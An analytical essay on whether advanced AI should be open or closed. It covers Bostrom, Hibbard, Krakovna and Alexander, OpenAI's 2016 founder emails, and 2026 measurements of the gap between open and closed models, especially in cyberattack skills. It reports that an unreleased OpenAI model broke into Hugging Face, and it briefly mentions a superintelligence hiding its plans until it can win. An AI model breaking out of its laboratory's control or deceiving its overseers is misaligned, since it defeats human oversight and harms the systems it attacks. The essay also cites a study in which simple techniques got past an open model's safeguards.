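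He also doubted that secrecy would work, because employees change jobs, big companies are bad at keeping secrets for long, and a design that takes years of gradual improvement would get out. But if AGI depends on a fairly simple trick that gives anyone who knows it a dramatic advantage, he thought there was a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, provided one trusts the people who know it.

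The critics' best answer on leaks is that even temporary secrecy can be useful. Szilard had hoped to gain only a year or two by keeping nuclear research secret. Unlike publication, a leak also tends to reach only a few competitors at first.

Goertzel's claim about quality is harder to dismiss. Bostrom pointed out that outsiders who can study a system can make it both more powerful and safer, but he saw a reason why safety might gain more. Developers constantly find out what their AI can do but get much less feedback on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders could correct this. The argument reverses for an exceptionally careful laboratory, because less careful outsiders would lower the average level of care, though Bostrom noted that most laboratories will think they are exceptionally careful.

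The open models of 2026 don't really test Goertzel's claim, though the evidence on their safeguards is discouraging. Companies train these models privately and publish the finished weights, so outsiders can adapt a model but had no part in building it. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues published the study for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Resistance to misuse is also only part of what Goertzel meant by robustness.

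### Secret projects

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered Alexander's 2015 essay directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need more computing power than all but a few institutions could afford. He also expected the winner of the race to be using that power fairly efficiently already, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. He argued that intelligence also depends on knowledge, and that an AI has to interact with the world to get more of it, which takes time.

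Mammal brains gave him another reason to doubt a hard takeoff. Their volumes vary by a factor of ten thousand, but the diameter of the network of connections stays at roughly 2.6 steps between neurons, because each neuron in a bigger brain has more connections. If AI works similarly, each added neuron will need more connections as the system grows, which makes Alexander's idea of increasing the number of neurons tenfold less plausible.

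Hibbard concluded that Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral might use published code, but that governments could detect their projects and stop them if the public insisted. He didn't share the founders' hope for many AIs of equal strength. He expected a few large ones, whose owners would use the money they earned from them to stay ahead. His greatest fear was that these owners would manipulate people through ordinary conversation, nudging them toward products and politicians. He asked, "But how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" and cited as a warning Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to conceal what its emissions software did.

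Hibbard was right about computing power, which Alexander has since admitted he didn't foresee. But Hibbard's fears justify inspection more than they justify publishing everything. A government can examine a company's computers, test its models and make it disclose what they are for, without giving attackers anything they can run. Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust on the road, and they didn't need the source code.

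Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar distinction in *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), an online discussion that Hibbard started. She supported transparency about what AI was for and how it worked, but thought that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous because laypeople might accidentally do harm with buggy code and bad actors might use code that nobody had safeguarded.

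Detection also works better against people who train a large model than against people who only run or retrain one. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, Hibbard later argued that algorithms alone don't help bad actors much, since bad actors would also need data about the world and would reveal themselves by gathering it. This turned out to be too optimistic, because language models learn largely from text already online, and hardly anyone notices another program copying web pages. Someone who downloads a trained model doesn't need to gather that text, because the weights already contain what the model learned.

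Other critics thought that a single leader, even a secretive one, might be safer than an open race. According to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, DeepMind once had enough of a lead to stop and check its work before doing something really dangerous. OpenAI reduced that lead by becoming a credible rival, and would help create more rivals by sharing its results. Even two careful laboratories could rush, because each would trust itself more than the other.

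That argument holds only if the leader would use its lead to work on safety, and outsiders can't know whether it would. Keeping AI closed also doesn't prevent an accident inside the laboratory. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hibbard's fear of secret projects applies fairly well to that case, although OpenAI disclosed what happened.

### Deciding what to publish

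Krakovna argued in *Clopen AI* (August 2016) that complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed "really bad." The title uses the mathematical term for a set that is both closed and open. She separated strategic information, such as a laboratory's goals, forecasts and ethics board, from technical information, such as papers, data and code. She thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because even experts often struggled to reproduce a neural network's results from the published paper.

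She thought it would be extremely unsafe to release all the code needed to run an AGI, since anybody with enough computing power could start it and it might copy itself across the internet. But she didn't want laboratories to withhold everything. She thought they could publish the objective function, the part of the program that specifies the AI's goal, and withhold the part that makes the AI good at achieving it. Outsiders could then judge whether the goal was acceptable.

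This proposal fits current AI poorly. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with various rewards, and a list of those objectives gives only a rough idea of how the finished model will behave. The weights determine that behavior, but Krakovna didn't list them among the technical information. By her reasoning, they are the most dangerous item to publish, because anyone who has them can run the model without having to reconstruct it.

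Bostrom went through the kinds of openness more systematically in his paper of the same year:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Good, if they don't reveal too much else | More people can find and fix dangers |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
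| Science and source code | Good in the near term, doubtful in the long term | Wider use now, but a closer race later |

He thought "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable" in the near term. Free software reaches more people, and he expected AI to bring large benefits, such as preventing some of the 1.2 million road deaths each year.

His long-term verdict depends partly on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive now could gain a great deal if openness brought forward a superintelligence that cured diseases and extended lives. If future generations count equally, humanity's survival matters much more, so the closer race he worried about was a serious drawback.

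He also asked who would gain power from openness, and found that it depends on whether ideas or computers are scarce. In a simple model, building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found any given idea with probability p, and a group of n researchers who share everything with each other has found it with probability q:

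$$p=1-e^{-ry},\qquad q=1-e^{-rny}$$

The group is then more likely than the lone researcher to have all the ideas by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^k$$

Suppose one researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, and a group of 20 has about an 88% chance. If everyone keeps secrets and the AI takes three ideas, the group is nearly 700 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the group is about nine times as likely. Openness therefore improves the odds of a small group, including a careless one, when progress is limited by ideas. If progress is limited by computers, as Hibbard expected, the richest companies and governments stay ahead even if ideas are shared. Events since then have been closer to what Hibbard expected.

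Bostrom considered a compromise in which a laboratory starts open and closes later. Early openness does little harm if advanced AI is far off, because the research would have spread before it arrived anyway. But a laboratory that can close at any time hasn't committed itself to sharing, and preventing a monopoly was a main reason for openness. OpenAI's leaders had already privately agreed to this compromise.

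### What OpenAI's founders agreed in private

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk about the interviews in which OpenAI's founders had praised open-sourcing AI. He wrote that open-sourcing was no panacea, that it was "actually very dangerous" and that it might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counterarguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the email from the documents in Musk's lawsuit.

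Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied with a summary of the essay. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an enormous amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He didn't dispute this, and wrote that the laboratory should become less open as it came nearer to succeeding. He took the word "Open" in its name to mean that AI, once built, should benefit everyone, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science." For the time being, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes." Musk answered "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis had written.

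Sutskever's reasoning follows the accident version of the objection. The danger he described is that an unscrupulous builder's AI is unsafe and takes off, whatever the builder wanted from it. He didn't discuss a Dr. Evil with an obedient AI, which Levy had asked about, or whether defenders could keep up with such a villain. Unlike the Model T story, his argument assumes that the builder would need overwhelming computing power.

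The founders had therefore accepted much of the critics' case within weeks, while Altman's public statement was still that superhuman AI would "just be open source." The change was partly public. In the petition discussion that March, Krakovna quoted an interview in which an OpenAI researcher said, "We are not obligated to share everything." The researcher called the company's name a misnomer in that sense, though sharing was still the default.

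OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's reply and Musk's "Yup" that March to show that Musk had understood that the mission didn't imply open-sourcing AGI. Trial documents later revealed that Hassabis had prompted the exchange. Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence that he had thought carefully, but it makes it hard to believe that OpenAI's later secrecy surprised him.

OpenAI made the new position official in April 2018, when it wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. It would share more research on safety and policy instead, which is close to what Bostrom had recommended. It released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version in February 2019 and ending with the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The two students at Brown had largely undone this nine-month delay after six months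 by publishing their copy.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep its models closed. Its leaders say they realized in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise as a nonprofit. They created a for-profit company, and from 2020 it sold access to its best language models instead of publishing the weights. The company would probably have kept its models closed even if nobody had compared AI to nuclear weapons, so its secrecy is weak evidence that the objection persuaded anyone there.

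### How far open models trail closed ones

If the leading companies had published every model's weights on launch day, attackers would have had the best public AI immediately. The time open models take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how long keeping models closed has delayed attackers.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each major open model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Because no better open model had followed, the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most earlier flagship open models were also between two and six months behind at launch.

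In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyberattack skills on 70 short tasks and on its simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. It was also cheaper to run, at about $6 a task compared with $15. In October, Barry reported a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

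| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyberattacks through most of 2025, so the gap has since narrowed. In December, AISI wrote that its July estimate had broadly held.

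It isn't clear whether open models catch up faster in hacking than in other areas. Epoch AI's figures suggest they catch up more slowly. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model in hacking, which suggests they catch up faster.

The true gap may be longer than these scores imply. *How far behind are open models?* argues that closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and care less about benchmark scores, so their lead on real work is probably larger. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But the gap could also be shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and a determined attacker might.

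These measurements also show that one company can do little by itself to prolong the delay. Attackers can use any strong model that is freely available, so the delay ends as soon as any developer releases one. OpenAI's decision to stop publishing, for example, could not prevent Z.ai or Moonshot AI from publishing.

### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. According to Fasano and colleagues, the restricted release of Mythos Preview gave trusted defenders about five months to look for flaws before an open model with similar abilities appeared, though many of the flaws the defenders found were still unrepaired. That open model, GLM-5.3, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It based them on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

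A developer can give defenders a head start and still publish the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was initially letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By mid-September, CAISI was assessing it as an open-weight model, so the partners had a head start of about a month.

A delay by itself only postpones harm. Suppose that once a certain model is public, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year (an invented figure). Keeping the model closed for five more months avoids about 0.4 percentage points of risk, but after that the risk is 1% a year. The delay is worth much more if defenders use it to reduce the 1%. Five months is long enough to repair many old software flaws, but not to build defenses against pathogens.

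Keeping models closed also gives defenders a continuing advantage, because closed models keep improving while open ones catch up. A hospital with access to the latest closed model can look for weaknesses in its systems before attackers can find them with a later open model. But this helps only organizations that have access and can act on what they learn.

Defenders without access to a closed model may need an open one. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A closed laboratory had lost control of an AI, and the victim used a freely available one against it, much as Altman had imagined in 2015. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos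 of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

The incident is the best example the founders' side has, but it is only one case, and Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most victims. Attackers also use open models. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

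### Alexander's change of mind

Alexander no longer opposes open models. He calls himself neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which he wrote after more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter supporting open weights. He doubts open weights can last, but would rather wait for that to become clear than use political capital on a ban. He believes most AI safety organizations have stayed neutral too.

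On accidents, Alexander points out that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the big companies have no solution for hobbyists to undermine. If the companies do find one, he expects them to be about six months ahead of the best open model. Their AIs could use that time to warn people and prepare, and he thinks defenders would keep the advantage afterward. This is surprisingly close to Altman's answer to Levy, except that a few companies own the protective AIs. Alexander can accept it now that he knows how much computing power it takes to improve a model.

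He argues that people hate to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has happened. He would therefore campaign in advance only against dangers for which waiting until the first small disaster would be too late, such as a superintelligence that hides its plans until it can win. He does not include misuse by criminals with open models, because he thinks they would do some billions of dollars of damage and then the government would step in.

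He finds bioterrorism scarier but reasons about it the same way. He notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects governments to panic as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills two people.

This relies on somebody attempting a small attack at the right time, and Alexander admits there might not be one. Suppose such attempts happen once every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of at least one attempt in those two years is only about 33%, and the attempt might fail without anyone learning that AI had helped. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone will be enough to alarm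 people. He may be right about hacking, but a government frightened by hackers might restrict only the models that are good at hacking.

A ban would also leave every published model in circulation. Alexander's approach works if the models already public when the first serious attack happens can't yet cause a catastrophe, and if governments then stop the release of stronger ones. He notes that the best open models come from China, so a ban in the United States would not be enough.
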